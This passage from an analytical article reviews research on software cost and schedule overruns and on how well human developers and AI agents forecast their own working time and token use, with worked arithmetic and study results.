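By this formula, 41% of them cost more than four times the estimate and 5% cost more than twenty times. If costs followed a bell curve, overruns of twenty times would be practically impossible. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail. The curve fitted to IT projects has an infinite mean, so the average of a sample would never settle, no matter how many projects it included.

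Suppose ten jobs have the same forecast cost, nine of them match it, and the tenth costs twenty times as much. The bias factor, which is the geometric mean of forecast cost divided by actual cost, is 0.74. That looks like a modest underestimate, but the whole batch costs 2.9 times its forecast. Someone who pays for the batch therefore needs the ratio of total actual cost to total forecast cost as well as the bias factor.

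Cost and schedule overruns can also differ. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013, *Overspend?*) studied 1,355 public-sector projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

### Low bids and work that changes to fit

A record of finished projects contains only the estimates that somebody accepted. Suppose a job needs 100 days, and each bidder is equally likely to estimate 80, 100 or 120. If five bidders compete and the lowest estimate wins, there is an 87% chance that at least one estimates 80, and the winning estimate averages 83 days. Over many such jobs, the work would run 21% over the winning estimates, even though the bidders are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the number of bidders or the uncertainty about the job grows.

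In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) tested whether selecting low estimates leads to overruns, using a statistical model and an experiment in which 20 developers each estimated and then completed the same five tasks. Such selection could account for much of the overrun. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this, though other explanations were possible.

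Transport researchers used the same reasoning to answer Flyvbjerg's claim that persistent overruns on public projects point to deliberate underestimation. They argued that honest forecasts would also lead to persistent overruns if officials used them to choose which projects to build, so the overruns alone can't prove that anyone lied.

*How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* (Jørgensen) describes a field study in which researchers invited 35 companies to bid for one software project and hired four of them to build it separately. They chose one mainly for its low price, two for price and competence together, and one mainly for competence. The first three overran their costs by 130 to 174%. The fourth overran by 15%, but it had asked more than seven times the price of the cheapest. Four companies are too few to separate the winner's curse from differences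 in skill, and the two probably go together. Companies with relevant experience bid 60% more on average than those without it. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) later had 104 professional developers estimate programming tasks and take a test of programming skill, and found that the least skilled gave the lowest and most over-optimistic estimates for the larger tasks. A client who picks the lowest bid may therefore get both an underestimate and a less skilled team.

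If selection matters this much, overruns should be smaller where nobody competes on price. Jørgensen reports in an InfoQ article that in-house projects show no general tendency to overrun and sometimes come in under their estimates.

The second distortion arises after the estimate is made. Developers know the estimate they are supposed to meet and can often meet it by dropping a feature or testing less. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2001) examined this in two case studies and two experiments in *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work*. When an estimate was too low, developers tended to adjust the work to fit it on projects with vague requirements and a strong concern for cost, while projects with clear requirements and a strong concern for quality overran. In one experiment, programmers with an over-optimistic estimate spent less effort on their tasks and made more errors than programmers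 with a realistic one.

An estimate that is too high can also be self-fulfilling, since people may use up the time they have. Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long tasks took when developers estimated 30, 60 or 120 minutes, and concluded that developers fill the time available, work to hit the target, or both. Either habit makes the estimates look better than they were. A record of estimated and actual hours can't show this unless it also describes what the developers delivered.

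### Experiments with professionals

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the same job to estimate, whether or not it goes ahead. They can then change one detail of the request and measure how much the estimates change.

The detail that researchers have tested most is a number from the client. People's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Jørgensen and Sjøberg found that an early indication of the required effort strongly affected estimates even when they told the estimators to regard it as irrelevant. Erik Løhre and Jørgensen later ran three experiments with 381 software professionals. Contrary to their expectations, they found no reduction in the effect when the number was vague or came from a source with little credibility. Løhre told Science Norway that a homeowner who asks a plumber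 whether a bathroom will take a week makes an overrun more likely than one who asks how long the job will take.

Wording can have a similar effect. In experiments that Jørgensen summarises in his advice to clients, developers gave much lower estimates for work described as a "minor extension" than for the same work described as new functionality. Mentioning future contracts can also encourage wishful thinking. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad hired 374 developers from outsourcing companies to find out who is most susceptible to irrelevant information. Aranda (2012) reported in *Software development estimation biases* that nearly every kind of developer was affected, and that the bias was greater among those who put more weight on relationships and social context. These developers may search a specification for hints about what the client would like to hear.

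Earlier estimates can also anchor later ones. In an experiment with 56 professionals from one company, half first estimated a small task and half a large one, and then all estimated the same medium-sized task. Those who had started with the large task gave higher estimates for the medium-sized one. The result held among 17 professionals from a second company.

These results suggest that estimates are easy to manipulate, but most come from short exercises in which the estimators faced no consequences for being wrong. Jørgensen and Grimstad therefore ran a field experiment in which they paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects. Aranda (2011) reviews the experiment in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. Each company was randomly given either the original specification or an altered one,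 with changes such as a shorter text with the same content, a note that the client expected a low cost, or a short development period. The effects were much smaller than in comparable laboratory experiments. Companies that have time to analyse a project, and a commercial reason to get it right, evidently rely less on irrelevant or misleading information. Although the laboratory results are good evidence that anchoring exists, they don't reliably show how much it costs a real client.

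Professionals also give inconsistent estimates for the same task. Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced developers to estimate 60 tasks over three months, and included six of the tasks twice without telling them. A developer's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, with a correlation of 0.7. Since the task was unchanged, this difference is noise. It also limits accuracy, because two widely different estimates for the same task can't both be right.

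With so much noise, a realistic range has to be wide, but developers' ranges are usually too narrow. The InfoQ article describes the evidence for this as strong. In a 1997 experiment by Terry Connolly and Doug Dean, student programmers gave ranges they were 98% sure would contain their actual effort, but only about 60% of the ranges did. Training the students to think about the extremes raised this only to about 70%.

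One reason is that people seem to pay little attention to the percentage in the request. Karl Halvor Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges on general knowledge questions and found that the width hardly changed with the confidence level requested. When they asked how sure people were of their 90% ranges, the answer could be 50% or less. So the ranges partly misrepresent what people believe. A person may offer a range that seems informative, and a manager who receives "between 20 and 400 hours" may well think the developer doesn't know the job.

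### Formal models against expert judgement

An obvious response to noisy and suggestible estimators is to replace them with a formula. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. In its simplest form, for a small team doing familiar work, it computes effort in person-months from the size of the program in thousands of lines of code:

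effort = 2.4 × size^1.05

A program of 10,000 lines needs 27 person-months by this formula. Because the exponent is above 1, a program ten times as large needs about eleven times the effort. A second formula turns effort into calendar time:

duration in months = 2.5 × effort^0.38

For the same program, this gives just under nine months, which implies a team of about three. Fuller versions of the model multiply the effort estimate by ratings for factors such as the programmers' ability and how reliable the software has to be.

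The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, which removes one source of noise. But someone has to supply those inputs, and nobody knows how many lines of code a program will have before it is written. An estimator who underestimates the work will probably underestimate the program's size too.

Companies have mostly preferred expert judgement to formal cost models. In the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, between 13% and 26% of organisations used a formal model, while up to 86% consulted experts. The Dutch survey found no gain in accuracy from formal models. In that survey, projects estimated with function points, which measure software's size by what it does for its users, had larger overruns than the rest. That comparison is weak because companies may use models for their hardest projects.

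Jørgensen made a better comparison in a 2007 review of 16 studies that tested both approaches. Expert judgement was more accurate on average in ten of them. Experts tended to be more accurate when they knew something about the project that the model left out, or when nobody had fitted the model to the company's own data. Four of the studies also combined the two methods, and the combinations were about as accurate as the better one. In many other fields, simple statistical models match or beat experts. Experts probably do better in software because projects differ in ways that a few ratings don't capture, and because few companies have enough comparable projects to fit a model well.

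### Remedies tried on real projects

Reference class forecasting turns Kahneman and Tversky's advice about the outside view into a procedure for project planning. Planners first pick a class of past projects that is broad enough to give useful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new project. They then calculate how much each project's actual cost differed from its estimate. Finally, they use the distribution of these differences to forecast the new project's cost, usually by adding a margin to its estimate based on how much risk of an overrun they will accept.

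Of the 4,677 IT projects, for example, 60% stayed within their estimates and 89% cost no more than twice their estimates. A planner who accepted a 60% chance of staying within budget would therefore add no margin, while one who wanted a chance of about 90% would have to double the budget. This method doesn't require the planner to imagine what might go wrong. But it adds the same margin to every project in the class, so it corrects a shared bias without showing which projects are in trouble. The tail of the distribution is also so heavy that no affordable margin would cover the worst cases.

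By 2011, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, the method was mandatory for large public projects in Britain and Denmark. Governments' trust in the method doesn't show that it works. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke provided more direct evidence in 2016. They compared it with common project-forecasting methods on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time.

Averaging several people's estimates cancels errors that point in different directions, but leaves any optimism they share. Discussion may reduce that optimism too. Moløkken and Jørgensen asked 20 professionals to estimate a software project alone and then in five groups of four with mixed backgrounds. The groups' estimates were less optimistic than the average of the individual estimates and closer to what the project had taken, perhaps because the groups thought of more of the necessary activities.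 However, the study used only one project, and most people had underestimated it, so anything that raised the estimates would have looked like an improvement.

Checklists of easily forgotten activities are meant to prevent the same omissions. Muhammad Usman and colleagues developed checklists with software teams and reported in 2018 that estimates became more accurate in the two companies with usable data, mainly because the teams underestimated less. The teams were not randomly assigned, so other changes at the companies may have contributed.

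Feedback has done surprisingly little to reduce estimators' overconfidence. In Gruschke and Jørgensen's *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, five students and ten professionals worked through a series of programming tasks. For each one, they estimated the effort, stated how uncertain they were, did the task and then saw how far off they had been. Most were overconfident at the start and remained so. Those who improved had an explicit rule for judging their uncertainty, though having a rule did not guarantee improvement. People who learn how long a similar task took can use that time directly in their next forecast, but these participants had to work out for themselves what their past errors implied about the next one.

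That step is easier if the manager sets the range and the developer estimates how likely the work is to fall outside it. If the developer's estimate is 100 hours, the manager asks how likely the work is to exceed 150, instead of asking for a range that is 90% certain. The developer can answer by recalling how often similar jobs ran more than 50% over. Jørgensen tried both questions on 47 projects in one company and 12 in another, and reported in 2004 that asking for the probability produced more realistic assessments. It also removes the temptation to look competent by giving a narrow range, because the manager has already set the range.

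### Developers' forecasts of their own speed with AI

In 2025 METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon estimates, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. They then did the tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use the tools for each one.

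The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the study, they still believed AI had saved them time, by 20% according to Dubach (2026). For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have forecast 76 minutes with it, taken 119, and later believed they had taken 80.

Outsiders did no better here. Economists predicted time savings of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%, both more than the developers expected. The observers of the tutorial students, by contrast, had been more cautious than the students. In early 2025 nobody had a good record of how these tools affected experienced developers, so the outsiders could not base their predictions on past cases.

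The error that persisted after the work is the more striking one, but poor memory for time doesn't fully explain it. To judge how much time AI had saved, the developers had to compare the hours they spent with the hours they would have spent without it. They never saw the second figure for the same task, so experience alone couldn't correct their belief.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less among the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because participation now depended on what developers expected from AI. Some refused to do half their work without it. Between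 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. As with competitive bids, forecasts influenced which tasks were recorded, but here the record left out the largest savings instead of the largest overruns.

The developers' forecasts may still have been somewhat informative. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Self-reported gains remain much larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because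 they had the earlier trial in mind.

Time was also hard to measure in the later study, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some found it hard to say how many hours a task had taken them.

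## Tests of agents predicting how long they will run

An agent's working time is easier to measure than a developer's, because a timer can start when the agent receives a task and stop when it finishes. Two studies from 2026 compared such measurements with forecasts the models had made beforehand. Garikaparthi's study, published in March, mostly used tasks that a model finishes in seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's, published in October, used tasks ranging from exam questions to training a small language model.

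### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 tasks of seven kinds, including writing code, finding bugs, summarising documents and telling stories. The easiest task is to write a program that prints "hello world", and one of the hardest is to write a regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, while two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, ran locally on data-centre chips.

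Each model saw a task with the question "How long will it take you to complete this?" and had to reply with a number and a unit. It then did the task while a timer ran from the request to the end of the response. Responses took between 1 and 90 seconds. In this part of the study, the models wrote one response without using tools, so they weren't working as agents.

| Model | Median forecast ÷ actual | Correlation of forecast with actual time | Hard pairs ordered correctly (of 26) | Counter-intuitive pairs ordered correctly (of 11) |
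|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 15 | 6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 14 | 5 |

At its median ratio of forecast to actual time, GPT-5 would forecast about a minute for an answer that takes ten seconds. Both OpenAI models gave somewhat longer forecasts for tasks that took longer. The open models' forecasts had no significant correlation with the actual times, and more than half of these forecasts were too short. The headline finding that models overestimate by four to seven times therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models. It also depends on using the median or the mean. OLMo3-7B has a median ratio of 0.55 but a mean ratio of 1.48, because a few very high ratios pull up the mean.

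OLMo3-7B's forecasts were 1.8 times the actual duration for tasks labelled easy and 0.39 times for tasks labelled very hard, so they responded too little to difficulty. This resembles Vierordt's law, the tendency of people to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Sorting tasks by how long OLMo3-7B took on them could create this pattern artificially, but the labels roughly reflect how long the tasks take commercial models, so they don't depend on OLMo3-7B's own runs.

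The size of the error also depends on how fast the model works. GPT-5's median overestimate was 7.8 times when it was set to reason the least before answering and 3.8 times when it was set to reason the most. Garikaparthi attributes the smaller error to longer runtimes, which were closer to the forecasts, and not to better knowledge of how long the work would take.

In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B writes three to five times as many tokens and takes correspondingly longer. This mode lowered the median ratio of forecast to actual time from 0.78 to 0.59, which Garikaparthi takes as evidence that the model's forecasts leave out its reasoning time. But if the runs took at least three times as long and the ratio fell by only a quarter, the forecasts must have become much longer too. They seem to have covered most of the extra time, though not necessarily because the model accounted for its reasoning.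 The forecasts also correlated more strongly with the actual times in this mode, at 0.44.

The question's sample answers, "30 seconds" and "2 minutes", may have inflated the forecasts, because both are longer than many of the tasks took. The experiments on software professionals showed that numbers like these can anchor people's estimates, but nobody has checked whether they also anchored these forecasts.

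### Choosing the longer of two tasks

A manager agent that has to start the longest job first only needs to know how the tasks rank by duration, so Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. The models answered correctly for close to 100% of random pairs. The two tasks often differed in duration by a factor of two to four, and simple rules, such as expecting code to take longer than a summary, were usually enough to identify the longer one.

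The main test therefore used 26 pairs chosen so that such rules would fail. Five pairs had durations within 5% of each other, and ten paired different kinds of task that had similar durations. In the other eleven, the counter-intuitive pairs, the task labelled harder finished first. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise labelled easy, took 4.7 seconds, while a task about swapping two variables, labelled trivial, took 20.3 seconds.

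Overall accuracy was between 46% and 58%, close to guessing. GPT-5 got only two of the eleven counter-intuitive pairs right, and random guessing would do that badly 3% of the time. From this, Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 relied on apparent difficulty instead of knowledge of its own speed, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If four models guessed independently, there would be a 12% chance that at least one got two or fewer right, and the other three models tested got five or six right. In four of the eleven pairs, the average times differed by less than 8%. In one of those four, the harder task was slower on average but counted as the faster one because it was faster in most of the repeated runs.

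Difficulty usually predicts duration well, but a forecaster who relies on it will fail on pairs chosen because their difficulty is misleading. GPT-5's score on these pairs suggests how it forecasts. The near-perfect score on random pairs better indicates how often a manager agent would start the right job first, at least when the jobs differ as much as those did.

### Recall and work with tools

After each task, Garikaparthi asked the model how long its response had taken, without giving it any timestamps. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's averaged 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B's average estimate was close, at 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but its individual estimates were unrelated to how long each task had taken. Doing both tasks in a pair also did not make the models meaningfully better at judging which had taken longer.

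The recall question had no sample answers, so it offers a weak check on whether such answers anchored the forecasts. GPT-5 overestimated by a factor of 1.7, much less than in its forecasts, but GPT-4o's overestimate rose to a factor of 5.2, so sample answers can't fully explain the overestimates.

Only the last experiment involved agents. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each attempted six jobs, such as building a landing page, refactoring old code and writing a test suite, with a command line, Python and a text editor. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, after forecasts that were between 5.9 and 26 times too long. GPT-4o completed two. Garikaparthi summarises the forecasts as 5 to 10 times off, but GPT-4o doesn't fit that description:

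| Job | GPT-5's time | GPT-5's forecast ÷ actual | GPT-4o's time | GPT-4o's forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | 53 s | 6.8 | 8 s | 11 |
| Debugging | 44 s | 9.5 | 12 s | 15 |
| Data analysis | 41 s | 5.9 | 616 s | 0.4 |
| Command-line tool | 75 s | 8.0 | 615 s | 0.8 |
| Refactoring | 67 s | 7.1 | 609 s | 0.5 |
| Test suite | 57 s | 26 | 611 s | 2.0 |

GPT-4o's four long runs ended within seven seconds of one another, which suggests that a ten-minute limit stopped them. If so, their durations are weak evidence of how long the work would have taken.

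Multiplying the ratios by the times gives the forecasts. Both models predicted about four minutes for the data analysis. GPT-5 finished it in 41 seconds, while GPT-4o was still working after ten minutes. For the test suite, GPT-5 predicted about 25 minutes and took one, while GPT-4o predicted about 20 and took ten. The forecasts depended much more on the task than on the model. Twelve runs are only weak evidence, but a similar pattern appears in the larger study.

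### Forecasts for 222 longer tasks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Fifty-two are difficult exam questions, which an agent answers without looking anything up. The others involve work such as fixing software, searching the web, operating a desktop computer, editing slides or reproducing a research paper's results. The three agents were Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in Codex. All three ran at the highest reasoning setting.

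For each task, the agent read the instructions and predicted how many minutes it would take. It did the task in a separate session, working until it decided it was done. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits, which avoided the problem with GPT-4o's ten-minute runs. The 666 timed runs cost about $10,000 in model access at list prices.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts too high | Bias factor | Typical miss | Slope (95% interval) |
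|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) |

All three agents tend to overestimate how long they will run, but Fable 5.1 and Astra do so only mildly, and about a third of their forecasts were not overestimates. The larger problem for these two is that their errors vary widely. Fable 5.1's forecasts are only 1.3 times too long on average, but they typically miss by a factor of 2.6, so a forecast of 4 or 26 minutes for a ten-minute task would be an ordinary error.

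Sol's forecasts had much larger errors than the other two agents' forecasts, but this seems to be mostly because Sol finished sooner, not because it predicted longer runtimes. All three agents had the same median forecast, and Sol had by far the shortest median runtime. Again, agents that took different amounts of time gave similar forecasts.

The overestimates are much smaller than those Garikaparthi found for GPT-5. The models are newer, but they also had longer tasks and the highest reasoning setting. In the earlier study, a higher setting brought GPT-5's runtimes closer to its forecasts. At the lower settings that many people use, the newer agents would probably finish sooner, so they might well overestimate by more.

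### What a correction can fix

If one task takes 100 times as long as another, its forecast is about 60 times as long at a slope of 0.89, and about 170 times as long at Astra's slope of 1.12. On this measure, all three agents distinguish long tasks from short ones fairly well, and their bias doesn't change much with task length. A user can therefore correct Sol's bias the same way as the hypothetical Agent B's, by dividing every forecast by three.

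Dividing forecasts by a constant can remove their bias but not their scatter. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published figures imply that dividing Sol's forecasts by three would reduce its typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6. Fable 5.1 and Astra have little bias, so correcting for it would barely change their results. After correction, all three would typically be off by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8, so Sol's forecasts are about as informative as the others'.

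Because the scatter is so large, the best correction would also move very long and very short forecasts towards the average for similar tasks, as Kahneman and Tversky recommended for people. An extreme forecast, such as Astra's forecast of 80 hours, is more likely than a moderate one to contain a large error. A forecaster with imperfect information should therefore be more cautious about extremes than a slope near 1 implies.

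The correction factor must also come from past runs that resemble the new ones, and a change of harness can make it outdated. In the comparison described earlier, Fable 5.1 took 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post by the same researchers from August 2026, reported that forecasts by its predecessor, Fable 5, for program-rebuilding tasks were within 20% of each other in the two harnesses. If the runtime changes and the forecast doesn't, the user needs a new factor.

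An agent's bias also depends on the tasks. On the earlier set of 235 tasks in the August post, Fable 5 overestimated its runtime by a factor of about 3 and Sol by a factor of about 7. In the October study, Sol's bias factor was about 3. If the two figures are comparable averages, a user who divided Sol's October forecasts by seven, based on the August result, would have predicted less than half the actual runtime.

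A different mix of tasks may explain part of the change. Exam questions made up a third of the August set and less than a quarter of the October set. According to the August post, the overestimates were largest on short tasks. Some forecasts for tasks of several hours were about right.

An agent could also seem to overestimate because it gives up early on tasks it can't do. To check this, the researchers kept only the 260 runs in the August data that scored at least 95%. Fable 5 still overestimated by a factor of 3.1, and Sol's factor rose to 9.9. Giving up therefore can't explain the bias, although tasks that agents succeed at may also be shorter than the rest.

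### Better models or a wider range of tasks

The slopes near 1 are surprising because in the preliminary ProgramBench study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8's longest run took 177 minutes, almost 18 times as long as its shortest, but with a slope of 0.24 its forecast would only double over that range. GPT-5.5's runs took 5 to 38 minutes, and with a slope of 0.19 its forecast would rise by about half.

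Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tended to guess similar durations. Opus 4.8 had a bias factor of 1.16, compared with 4.12 for GPT-5.5, only because it happened to work for about as long as they guessed, while GPT-5.5 finished much sooner.

The difference in runtime is hard to predict from the task. Both models passed a similar share of the hidden tests, 65% and 61%, and they generate text at similar speeds. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that the agents spent more than 80% of the time thinking and writing instead of waiting for tools, and that Claude Code generally takes about 2.5 times as many rounds of work as Codex. To forecast well, GPT-5.5 would have had to predict how soon it would treat the program as finished.

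Newer models may be better at forecasting, but a wider range of tasks can raise the slope on its own. Suppose three exam questions take an agent 1, 2 and 4 minutes, and three programming projects take it 30, 60 and 120. The agent forecasts 2 minutes for every question and 60 for every project. Within each group, it can't tell short tasks from long ones, so its slope is 0. Across all six tasks, its slope is 0.90, almost the same as those of Fable 5.1 and Sol.

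ProgramBench contains only one kind of task, while the October set combines exam questions with jobs that take hours, so a forecaster can get much of the order right just by telling the exam questions from the long jobs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had the same problem when they asked agents to work for a set time. Fable 5.1's slope was 0.59 across all tasks but only 0.24 when they compared runs of the same task, because they had requested longer times for the harder tasks. They do not report a similar breakdown for the forecasts, such as a slope for each benchmark.

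The studies also differ in ways that make direct comparison unreliable. In the preliminary study, each agent had to state its estimate in the first line of its output and then do the work in the same session, so it could have treated the estimate as a target. There is little sign of this, since it would have made runtimes follow the forecasts, and the two were barely correlated. GPT-5.5's runtimes may have varied mostly by chance, which would also have lowered its slope.

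Sol's runtimes on ProgramBench varied too little for a fairer comparison, even though the researchers used separate sessions for forecasting and working. Sol usually stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the program, so a slope relating its forecasts to its runtimes would be mostly noise. In the same test, Opus 5 had a median runtime of 93 minutes, and its runtimes varied more with the program. Both models tended to overestimate how long they would run.

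The wider range of tasks probably explains much of the higher slope. It could have raised the slope even if the models had learned nothing new about their own speed, though they may have. This matters little to a user with a mixed list of jobs, because a forecast that separates questions from projects already helps them decide what to wait for. But a programmer scheduling ten bug fixes needs forecasts that distinguish between tasks of the same kind, and the evidence that agents can do this is much weaker.

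The October results come from one run per task, so they mix errors in forecasting with ordinary variation between runs. They also depend on how busy the servers were and on the three routes the researchers used to access the models. The study covered only three agents from two companies because of cost. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published the same test for newer models.

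## Tests of agents predicting the tokens and money they will use

Token use is hard to predict largely because an agent resends the whole conversation with every request, so its total input grows much faster than the number of requests.

### How the input grows

Suppose each round adds 3,000 tokens to the conversation, mostly commands and their results. The first request then holds 3,000 tokens, the second 6,000 and the third 9,000. After n rounds, the agent has read

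total input = 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 3,000 × n(n + 1)/2

The input totals 630,000 tokens after 20 rounds and 2.46 million after 40, so an agent that misjudges the number of rounds by a factor of two misjudges its input by a factor of almost four. Only 60,000 of the tokens in the 20-round run are new. An agent that counted each file and test result it expected to read only once would underestimate its input by a factor of about ten, even if it predicted the number of rounds correctly.

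Token use also depends on when new material arrives. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file in round 5 of a 40-round run, it sends the file again in each of the 35 later requests, which adds 350,000 tokens. The same file opened in round 35 adds 50,000. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that any tokens added to the conversation in one stretch of a run are sent again with every request in the next stretch. In the paper's runs of GPT-5.4 on software problems, input made up 99% of all tokens.

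The cost grows more slowly than the token count because repeated input is cheaper. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's prices as $1.25 per million new input tokens and $0.125 per million repeated ones. If the server has stored everything it has already seen, input costs about 15 cents for the 20-round run and about 44 cents for the 40-round run. The cost triples while the number of tokens almost quadruples. Even at the discount, repeated input is about two-thirds of the cost of the longer run. In real runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues also found that repeated input cost more than any other kind of token in every phase of the work.

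### Forecasts made after inspecting the code

Bai and colleagues tested forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, with tests that check each fix. They ran their eight models on every problem and also asked the same agents to predict their token use. When forecasting, the agent could open files and run the existing tests but was not allowed to fix anything. It had to predict input and output tokens separately for each phase of the work. Each model made three forecasts per problem.

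The forecasts had a weak to moderate correlation with actual use. The highest was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, a correlation that explains only about 15% of the variation. Most models predicted output tokens better than input tokens. The exception was Kimi K2, which had the highest correlation for input, 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others on both.

All eight models tended to underestimate their token use, most of all for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use rose into the millions. A user could have got some idea from the forecasts of which problems would be expensive, but would have set the budget too low.

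These forecasts could also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on forecasting as on the task itself, but their forecasts didn't have the highest correlations. Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many tokens on forecasting as on the task, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6%. At Sonnet 4.5's rate, a forecast is worth making only if it often changes the decision whether to run the task.

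The instructions included a worked example in which an agent predicts 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. These numbers could anchor the forecasts, as a client's hint anchors a developer's estimate, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example. Only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Both underestimated by more than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example therefore evidently didn't cause the underestimation. It may well have acted as a helpful anchor, since it showed the agents how large the answer could be.

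Even in the example, the agent attributes its input tokens to the files it will read and the tests it will run. It never mentions resending the conversation, although the instructions asked for all tokens sent to the model, which includes resent tokens. An agent that doesn't know how its harness builds each request could easily count each file only once.

### Why runs of one problem differ

Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can use very different amounts on the same problem. The most expensive run on a problem usually cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. Runs varied most on problems with a high average cost.

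Bai and colleagues found that agents in the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A plan made beforehand would list each file once, so it would leave out this repeated work. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a problem to the next cheapest, then levelled off with further spending.

Agents generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi K2. An agent that expects to succeed will therefore tend to forecast too few tokens, and the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study expected success far too often.

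### A comparison with always guessing the median

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether agents' forecasts were better than a simple guess, which a correlation doesn't show. The guess was the same model's median use on other tasks of the same type. The study covered six models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent was asked to inspect the task and give a median forecast, a low figure that use should fall below only 5% of the time, and a high figure that use should exceed only 5% of the time.

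On 144 problems from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts missed by an average of 152,000 tokens, compared with 179,000 for a simple guess based on past runs. Both errors are large relative to its median run, which used 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other. Across the six models, the agents' errors were 12% to 22% smaller than those of the guess. Inspecting the problem helped, but someone with a record of past runs could get most of the accuracy without doing so.

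Forecasts made during the run had even less of an advantage. After each request, Ouyang and colleagues asked the model how many tokens the rest of the run would use. GPT-5.4 missed by 126,000 tokens on average, while a constant guess that ignored what the agent had done missed by 130,000. Across the six models, the improvement over the constant guess ranged from 2% to 13%.

The agents' ranges were too narrow, like developers' ranges. They should have contained 90% of the outcomes. On a set of software, search and question-answering tasks that the agents repeated many times, the ranges given at the start contained 53% of the outcomes, and those given during the run contained 77%.

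### Forecasts at every step of a run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, studied forecasts during a run more closely. They recorded an agent working through a task, then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, they asked whether it could still finish within a stated budget. The model had to answer with either a range for the budget it still needed or the word "impossible". Because the questions came after the recorded run, answering them couldn't change how the agent worked or add to its token count.

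The test used five models in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the budget was 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, where the agent looks up facts to answer a question, it was 3,500. The third environment was SWE-bench. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates a company that orders and sells electronics. There the agent forecast the company's spending, storage and remaining weeks instead of its own tokens. This is the only one of these tests in which agents forecast money directly, and they forecast the simulated company's money, not the cost of running the agent.

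The table shows how often the range contained the true value, among runs that succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
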